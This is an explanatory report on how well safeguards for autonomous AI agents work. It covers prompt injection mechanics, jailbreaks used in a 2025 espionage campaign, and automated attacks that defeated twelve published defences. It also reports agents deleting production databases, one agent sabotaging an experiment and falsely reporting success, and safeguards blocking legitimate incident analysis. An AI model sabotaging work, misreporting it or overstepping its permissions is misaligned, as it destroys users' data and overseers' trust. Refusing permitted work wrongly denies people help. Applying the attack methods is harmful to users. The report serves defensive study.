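# Effectiveness of safeguards for autonomous AI agents in deployment

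## What are AI agents, and what are their safeguards meant to stop?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. A language model alone takes in and produces text, but tools let it search the web, run code, send messages, change files or place orders. Companies now sell agents that write software, handle correspondence and work across office applications, often for hours without a person watching. A safeguard is any measure that makes a harmful action by an agent less likely, blocks it, or limits its damage.

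### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a time to meet Dana next week and book it. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself. It works inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools, runs its actions and enforces limits. The harness gives the model the user's instruction and a list of tools for searching mail, reading messages, reading the calendar and sending invitations. The model first outputs a request, in a fixed format, to search the mail for Dana's name. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs a request to open the latest message, in which Dana offers Tuesday or Thursday. A third request reads the calendar, and a fourth sends an invitation for Thursday at ten. The model's last output is an ordinary sentence reporting the booking to the user.

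*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls this a self-directed loop. The model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs a person's input. An agent differs from an ordinary automated script because nobody writes the sequence of steps in advance. If Dana's message had asked for a video call, the model would have looked for a way to set one up.

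Two features of the loop matter for safety. First, everything the tools return joins the same stream of text as the user's instruction, with no firm barrier between the two. Second, the harness, rather than the model, carries out each action, so software can inspect or refuse every action before it runs.

### Why the same model poses more risk as an agent

When a chatbot produces harmful text, a person still has to read it and act on it. An agent's tool call takes effect at once, sometimes irreversibly, as Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) point out in *Mind the GAP*. Ordinary errors also become more harmful, because an agent may act on a made-up file name that would only be a nuisance coming from a chatbot. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the damage grows with the sensitivity of the data the agent can reach, and that every outside source it reads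 gives attackers another way in. People also have less chance to intervene before a failure does harm, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as reported by the law blog Inside Privacy.

A less obvious reason is that developers have taught models to refuse harmful requests, and tested whether they do, mostly in conversation. Cartagena and Teixeira checked whether this training carries over to actions. They gave six leading models of February 2026 simulated tools in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals, and in most of their 17,420 runs tried to get the model to take a forbidden action. In some runs, the model declined the request in its closing message but had already made the forbidden call. There were still 219 such cases when the standing instructions told the model to check authorisation before using a tool. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, OpenAI's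 GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs where it refused, compared with 7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five older open-weight models (ones anyone can download) matched requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The requests in the tool version also named the tools, so the wording may explain part of the difference. Neither experiment covers the newest models, and both used mock tools, so they counted attempts rather than damage. The results are still good reason to treat a model's consistent refusals in chat as weak evidence of what it will do as an agent.

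### Four causes of harm

Researchers classify the risks in different ways. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on agent safety in long tasks, sorts them by whether they come from the user, the environment or the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the company's coding agent, leaves out malicious users and divides the agent's own failures into more types. Combined, the two schemes give four causes, each of which calls for different safeguards because a different party is at fault.

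Some users want an agent to cause harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from September 2025, when Anthropic detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with Claude. Such users often rely on a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. Asking the user to approve each step doesn't help in these cases, because the user wants the harmful steps to go ahead.

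In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads to redirect the agent. For example, a stranger might send an email containing a line that tells any agent reading it to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The user is the victim and has asked for nothing unusual.

**Agents can overstep or misjudge.** An Anthropic user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a software project. The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. This is an overeager action, a harmful step the agent takes to finish the user's task but which the user did not authorise. Misjudgement looks similar from outside. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the closest name, which might have been a colleague's. Such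 actions are hard to catch because they resemble sensible problem-solving.

**A model may pursue an aim of its own.** The clearest examples come from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional AI laboratory whose staff had overruled its objections to an experiment. The agent covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would change nothing, then reported success. Of the eleven other models in the same scenario, one made a single covert change and ten made none. The researchers were searching for failures and had developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini, so the rate doesn't show how often this happens in actual use.

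There is much less evidence of the fourth cause outside simulations. Claude models broke into real outside systems during misconfigured security tests, but Anthropic's own assessment, from September 2026, found recklessness and biased reasoning and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. If that assessment is right, the break-ins belong under the third cause. The two causes can be hard to tell apart, though, because an agent can hide what it did while still trying to complete the user's task. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by an independent evaluator of AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, and 25 of them combine overreach with some deception. For someone designing safeguards, the motive then matters less than the fact that the agent's own account of its actions is not a reliable check.

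### One risky action and the layers in its way

In the meeting example, suppose the stranger's email is in the inbox when the agent searches for Dana's message. Several layers of safeguards, run by different parties, could stop the theft of the ten messages.

The first is training, in which developers teach the model to rank the user's instructions above text that arrives through tools, and to recognise planted commands. If this works, the agent ignores the line and books the meeting. Training makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a prompt-injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and about 5–6% of the time when they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went.

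A second layer consists of classifiers, which are models, often smaller ones, that sort text or actions into acceptable and suspect. An input classifier scans the email before it reaches the agent, and an output classifier examines what the agent produces. In Claude Code, the input check leaves the suspect text in place and attaches a warning to it. The developer usually runs classifiers for its own products, and a company that builds on someone else's model can add more. Classifiers can also screen users' requests, so they are one of the few layers that help protect against a malicious user.

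If both layers fail and the model outputs a request to send the ten messages, limits on tools and networks can still block it. The harness can't carry out the request if the deploying company has given the agent no tool for sending mail, or allows mail only to approved recipients. Agents that execute code can be similarly restricted with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, systems and networks the agent can reach. These limits work regardless of what text the model has read, but only on the routes they cover. An invitation to an outside address, with the messages pasted into its description, might still get through.

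Several parties share responsibility for this layer. Casper and colleagues make the agent's developer responsible for restricting permissions to the current task, the deploying company for fitting them to its own setting, and the cloud platform for supplying isolated environments. Users also have much control, because they choose which accounts to connect. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that the potential damage from a failure grows with the permissions a user has granted.

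The next safeguard is approval before the agent acts. Either a person approves the action through a permission prompt, or a separate model, called an automated reviewer, allows or blocks it in the person's place. The user or the deploying company normally sets the rules. In Anthropic's applications, for example, a user can let Claude read the calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

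If the messages do go out, the deploying company can still use logging and response: it keeps records of tool calls, watches for anomalies and can withdraw the agent's access. These steps cannot recall the ten messages, but they may prevent another theft. METR found that no agent in its 44 cases had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But METR's catalogue is built largely on public reports, so it will miss incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed. Logs are also less effective against planted instructions than against overreach. Anthropic warns that once an injection has steered the agent, the record may show only a successful, authorised call.

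### How to measure a safeguard

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker achieves their goal. The two rates can differ widely. If 50 scenarios are each attacked ten times and 20 of the 500 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 4%. If those 20 successes fall in 15 different scenarios, the rate per scenario is 30%. The rate per scenario is closer to what an attacker who tries repeatedly can expect.

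Checks that allow or block actions need two further measures. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. In this invented example an automated reviewer judges 1,000 proposed actions:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |

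The false-negative rate is 3 in 20, or 15%, and the false-positive rate is 49 in 980, or 5%. Because dangerous actions are rare, about three-quarters of the actions the reviewer blocks are harmless, even though the false-positive rate looks low.

Making a check stricter usually means it misses fewer of the actions it should stop but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's own figures for Claude Code's automated reviewer show this tradeoff. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding a slower second stage that rechecked flagged actions cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17%.

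### Counting the work a safeguard prevents

A check that blocks everything has a false-negative rate of zero, but it makes the agent useless. An agent that rarely acts can also look safe in test results. Among the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls under ordinary prompts, in large part because it seldom used tools. It used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every time it did, the call was unsafe. It also used tools on just 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B.

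In Cartagena and Teixeira's test of six leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs under neutral instructions, while the other five did so in 21–33%. But Claude made no tool call at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11–24%. Declining to act is the right response to a forbidden request, so Claude's restraint may reflect good judgement. A safety score alone cannot distinguish judgement from general reluctance to act, so a fair test also measures how many legitimate tasks the agent completes.

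Safeguards that interrupt or block legitimate work can also weaken security. Users who tire of interruptions can run Claude Code with a setting that switches off every permission prompt. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating an intrusion by an autonomous agent. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff submitted the attack records to commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team finished the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

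## What harm have AI agents caused outside tests?

AI agents have caused harm both during tests and in ordinary use. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists this among several such escapes that summer. Outside tests, people have used agents to break into computer networks, and agents given routine work have deleted their users' data. Website owners and attackers have also planted thousands of instructions for agents on the web, but much less is known about the effects of those instructions.

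### An espionage campaign run with a coding agent

The fullest account of deliberate misuse is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded before Anthropic shut the campaign down. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, uses the slightly more cautious label "likely China nexus".

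The operators built software that broke each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to groups of Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also got past Claude's training with a role-play jailbreak, claiming to work for security firms carrying out defensive tests. People chose the targets and made a few other decisions, such as whether to move from scouting a network to breaking into it, and which data to take. In one sequence, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator's part took two to ten minutes.

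Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of its requests, which peaked at several per second. That figure measures the amount of work, and people still controlled the steps that determined how far each attack went. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs, so the campaign's main advantage was that a few people could attack many targets at once.

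The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. Monitoring therefore ended the campaign, but too late to protect the first victims. This is Anthropic's account of its own product. The company doesn't name the victims or estimate their losses, and it describes only what the attackers did through Claude.

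### The attacks of autumn 2026

A year later, governments were describing agent-driven attacks as a general problem. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post of 24 November 2026 from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined harnesses built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent harness, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

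The NCSC found that the agents exploited familiar weaknesses. It says they work faster than people, search more exhaustively and cost little to run. They also generate a lot of conspicuous traffic, which for now makes them easy to detect. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruders a foothold inside a network. The agency believes that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

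Evidence that actual attacks have risen is recent. Software makers had been finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities for months, but at the start of November experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

Japan has the most detailed numbers. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published monthly counts of reported personal-data breaches through unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*. Companies filed 166 reports in April 2026, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Reports per day rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in October. Companies filed 1,256 reports in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since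 April* (2026).

The regulator does not mention AI in its figures, however. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) links many of the breaches to AI tools but gives no proportion. The number of reports can also exceed the number of attacks, because a contractor and its client may both report the same event, and a single attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies. But the counts leave out finance and telecom companies, which report through other channels. The jump is too large to dismiss, but it covers reported breaches of all kinds, and nobody has published the share that involved agents.

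The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. (A presidential order requires the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The FBI named no victims or culprits. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has said that it responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), but neither agency has given a count.

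Artex's developers released it as open-source software in July, and the code-hosting site GitHub no longer carried it after 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. This is a rough measure of Artex's spread, and some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but removing the original evidently did little to stop the copies. As in the 2025 campaign, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

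Anthropic could ban the 2025 attackers because they were using its service. No company can cut off someone running an open model on their own machines, so stopping such an attack depends mainly on the target's defences.

### Planted instructions

Much of the alarm about prompt injection comes from researchers who attacked live products to show that they were vulnerable. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on anything malicious. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. Of the registry's 487 agent-related events, 285 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and only five of those 285 had real consequences for anyone.

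The registry also lists 110 attacks or attempted attacks seen in real use, 92 of which did harm. These include attacks of every kind, so the count doesn't show how many people have been hurt by planted instructions.

Several groups have searched the open web for such instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for nearly 4,000 typical phrases and reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

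Site operators had placed about four-fifths of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample, and most of the instructions were not attempts at theft. Across the full collection, about 4,000 were meant to protect content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing these instructions, smaller models reading plain text complied up to 8% of the time. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. The models only wrote summaries, so the experiment didn't measure what an agent with access to email or files might do.

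Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, and efforts to guide or repel AI systems. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete a user's files, but they were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the total may still be small.

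Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more pessimistic and argues that attackers are already using injections in real attacks. Its main example is a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, which contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI advertising checker to approve the scam. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in actual use.

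These surveys count attempts, and none tracked what happened to agents that visited the pages. An attempt does harm only if an agent reads the page, follows the instruction and has enough access to do damage. The surveys also cover only public pages, whereas an attacker targeting a particular company would more likely send an email or an invoice, which a web crawl would never find. In its December warning, the FBI mentions these routes and advises that no system reading outside material should be able to make payments or change records without human approval. The low quality of injections on public pages is therefore weak evidence that targeted attacks are rare.

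### Data lost without an attacker

Harm is easier to confirm when an agent destroys something that belongs to its own user. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, was doing a routine task for a startup called PocketOS. It found an access key in the company's code and used it to reach the live database that customers depended on. The agent then deleted the database and its backups, according to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026). *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) also reports that the deletion took nine seconds, which left no realistic chance for a person to intervene.

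*Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026) describes what appears to be the same incident and says the company lost its data only temporarily. The failure of safeguards is clearer, because PocketOS had left a powerful key where the agent could read it and backups where the agent could reach them. A restricted key or a separately protected backup would have limited the damage whatever the agent did.

In an earlier case, from July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. Kumar and colleagues record that the user had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. Evidently, the freeze was only an instruction to the model, and nothing in the software enforced it.

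A confused agent can do the same damage as a disobedient one. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test copy and destroyed it, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The agent reported its mistake, but backups recovered only part of the data. A more honest or more obedient model would not have helped, because the agent was wrong about which database it was working on. The developer had given it unrestricted permissions, and limiting its access to the test database would have prevented the loss.

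Other reports are less certain. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished television season. Such stories often begin with the affected user's own account, and outsiders can seldom check what permissions or instructions the agent had been given.

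Still, such failures are a substantial part of the known record. Kumar and colleagues list 92 safety failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. Security tests can miss this kind of failure altogether. The researchers compared their registry with InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 prompt-injection tests, and found that every test case began with an attacker, so an agent that did well on all of them could still delete the wrong database.

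### What the incident counts can support

Researchers and companies have compiled several collections of agent incidents, and their totals differ widely. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) starts from two public databases that summarise media reports and keeps 695 records after removing duplicates and irrelevant cases. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of harm without an attacker, twice as many as Kumar and colleagues found. Cyera sells software for securing agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. The different totals also reflect different definitions:

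| Collection | Records | What one record represents |
|---|---|---|
| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | 695 | A publicly reported failure between an agent and people |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | An agent-related event, including harmless demonstrations |
| Cyera | 188 | A case of damage with no attacker |
| METR | 44 | An agent acting clearly against its user's intention |

These totals can't be converted into rates, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed without trouble. They are also minimum counts, since a deletion that a developer quickly reversed from a backup would rarely make the news.

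Comparisons within a collection can also mislead. In the registry, 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% for systems that needed a person's approval. This gap may reflect how the cases came to light rather than an effect of approval. The approval group consists almost entirely of researchers' findings, with one attack in real use and one failure without an attacker, while the autonomous group contains 33 cases of these two kinds. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and leaving it out raises the overall share with real harm from 24% to 31%.

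The evidence that harm is increasing is strongest for misuse. British and American agencies that handle incidents directly have both described a wave of agent-driven attacks since the autumn, but they have not published enough to show how large it is. The evidence on planted instructions suggests an increase from a low base, but it covers only public web pages. There is no reliable trend for accidental damage. Kumar and colleagues stopped collecting data on 5 September 2026 and warn that yearly changes in their registry reflect what people disclosed. More reports could also just mean that more people are using agents.

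**Severity.** The worst documented cases were serious for the organisations involved. Spies got into major companies and government agencies, and a business was left without its live data. The total financial cost can't be calculated, and Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources reported them. They also left out the outcomes of safeguards, because public reports seldom establish which protections were in place and whether they worked. Individual cases can show how a particular protection failed, but measuring how often it succeeds requires controlled tests.

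## How does text planted by an attacker take over an agent?

Prompt injection is possible because tool results join the same stream of text as the user's instructions. The harness marks where each part came from, but the markers are only more text in that stream. Although developers train models to give some parts more authority than others, nothing in the stream enforces that ranking.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre contrasts prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it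 predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to assume that attackers will sometimes mislead the model.

### From planted text to tool call

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), gives a harmless example. A user asks an agent to book a tutoring session. The agent has tools for tutoring and unrelated tools for tracking health. It calls the tutoring tools one after another, and the last call books the session and returns a confirmation. Normally the model would then write the user a short summary.

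In the attacked version, the confirmation also contains text from the attacker, who wants the agent to record vital signs in the health log. The harness adds the whole confirmation to the model's input, as it does with any tool result. If the attack works, the model's next output is a request to make that entry. The harness runs the request because it has the right format and names a tool on the agent's list. The attacker only needs to be able to put text in something the agent will read, and doesn't need access to the user's account or the model.

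Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose pointless goals like this. A model that would otherwise obey planted text might refuse to send passwords to a stranger because the action looks dangerous. Logging someone's pulse doesn't look dangerous, so the test comes closer to measuring whether the model distinguishes instructions it should follow from planted ones.

### How a model judges who is speaking

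*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that models often identify the source of a text more by its writing style than by the markers that label it. The researchers took ordinary web passages and wrapped each one in five different markers in turn, including those for user text, tool output and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the same passages appeared in every marker, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

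Next, the researchers ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. This was 83% after the researchers removed every marker, and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as user text. The model internally represented text that sounded like reasoning as reasoning, whatever its label.

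This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% in the group with the least confusion and 70% in the group with the most. A further experiment suggests that style is a cause. The researchers forged passages in the style of a model's reasoning and added them to harmful requests in chat. These attacks succeeded 61% of the time, but 10% when another model reworded the same arguments in a different style.

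### What makes a hijack costly

Planted text is much more dangerous when an agent can read private data, takes in content that strangers can write, and can send data out. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily use this combination to steal data. For example, one GitHub connector let agents open private code, publish changes, and read public problem reports, which anyone can file. A stranger could therefore file a report that led an agent to publish private code.

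The meeting assistant described earlier has all three abilities, as would most useful office agents. The third is especially hard to remove, because an agent that can fetch a web address can include stolen data in the request. Users can also accidentally combine all three by connecting individually safe tools from different suppliers.

Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft, but a hijacked agent can still delete files without sending anything out. Willison also quotes a later guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, which covers this case by widening the third ability to include changing anything. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of the three in a session until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. Restrictions of this kind allow for the model being fooled, whereas most of the defences that researchers had proposed by 2025 were meant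 to prevent that.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers commonly teach models an instruction hierarchy that ranks the system's standing instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and last anything a tool returns. They train the model on conflicts between these levels and reward it for following the higher one. In adversarial training, they add attacks and reward the model for resisting them while still finishing the user's task.

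One weakness is that the model may learn the attacks instead of the ranking. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues explain in the OpenAI paper *GPT-Red* (2026) that collections of attacks are limited in size, so models quickly overfit to the patterns in them. Ye and colleagues similarly distinguish between a model that resists planted text because it perceives that the text came from a tool and one that resists because it recognises a familiar trick. Both look the same in a test that uses familiar tricks, but only the first kind of resistance would protect against a new one.

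*Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist injections, stopped almost all attacks built from standard templates, but an attacker model trained by trial and error still got through. The attacks left the model able to do its ordinary work, which suggests they exploited gaps in its training rather than simply overwhelming it.

Even a model that always knew where text came from would have trouble with some requests. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the agent has to take instructions from a web page. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) sorted test tasks by how much the user had left unspecified. With no defence, a standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43% of cases where the user had specified everything, and in 88% where the user had left the choice of action to outside content.

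### Screening the incoming text

Detectors check input and block or remove suspected injections. The simplest kind looks for known phrases, which an attacker can keep rewording. Most published detectors are small language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. They are easy to add to an existing agent and can stop crude attacks.

Better attacks may not look like attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared what worked on a small open model with what worked on GPT-5. Messages that claimed special authority were often enough to hijack the small model. They mostly failed against GPT-5, where the successful attacks blended into the task. One was a bill with the attacker's account in the payment details. A detector couldn't identify this attack from the bill alone, because it would also need information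 about who the user really owed money to.

Vague requests make this disguise easier. When Ma and colleagues attacked an agent protected by PIGuard, one of the stricter detectors, they succeeded in 17% of cases where the user had specified everything and 54% of cases where the user had left the action open. PIGuard and another detector, Protect AI, also removed harmless material that the agents needed, which cut the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half.

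Willison objects to products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, arguing that 95% is a failing grade in web security. The figure also depends on which attacks the seller tested, and an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

### Why fixed tests misled

Until late 2025, most researchers tested defences with static attacks. They often used AgentDojo, which simulates offices, banks and travel services where an agent does ordinary tasks while reading planted instructions. The original benchmark came with hand-written attack texts, so a defence could score well by recognising their wording.

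A low attack success rate could also have little to do with the defence. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would appear to work. The problem persisted after the first warnings about it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated methods to improve their attacks, while tests of defences still relied mainly on fixed templates.

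In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve published defences, adapting their method to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

The defences took four approaches:

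- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds wording tuned to block jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Detectors.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor screen text with a separate model.
- **Hidden checks.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while reading the suspect text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request swapped for a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

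The researchers used four kinds of attacker: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search by language models, and people. Each proposes attacks, tests them and revises the most promising ones. The search attack had up to 800 tries per scenario, but against most combinations of model and defence, the median number of tries before the first success was under 80.

Seven of the defences can be added to any model. The table gives their results on AgentDojo, with attack success rates per scenario:

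| Defence added | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
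| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so every combination in the last column would have looked perfectly secure in a static test. On Gemini, several defences barely lowered even the static attack's success rate. PIGuard protected it best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many tasks.

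The other five defences did no better. Attacks succeeded in 96–98% of cases against RPO, in 96% against Meta-SecAlign, and in every case tested against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

People were the most effective attackers. More than 500 entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because it sets hundreds of contestants against a single run of the search. The best individual who tried all 29 had a success rate of 75%.

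Some defences still made attacks harder. MELON cut the success rate of contestants' submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode from 11.1% to 0.4%. That wouldn't stop a persistent attacker, but it would produce many more failed attempts for someone monitoring the system to notice. An attacker who can practise on a private copy would avoid that risk of being noticed.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, so they gave the attackers ample computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the defence. Ma and colleagues tested a weaker attacker that had six rounds to improve its attack and could learn only whether each attempt had worked. Its success rate against PIGuard rose from zero to 28% on GPT-4o-mini, but only to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The defences therefore protect better against a casual attacker than the 2025 results suggest. Nasr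 and colleagues also left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads outside text, since planted text usually can't change such a plan.

### Three ways to automate an attack

Automated attack methods require different information about their target. Gradient search requires the model's weights. It calculates which small changes to the planted text would make the attacker's desired output more likely, tries some of them and repeats the process. The result often looks like gibberish wrapped around an instruction.

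In language-model search, one model writes candidate attacks, another scores the target's responses, and the first then improves the best candidates. This requires only the ability to run the target and observe its behavior. Reinforcement learning also updates the attacker model after each success or failure, so that it gets better at attacking in general. It can work even when the only feedback is whether an attack succeeded, but Kurakin and colleagues note that the attacks it produces tend to be similar.

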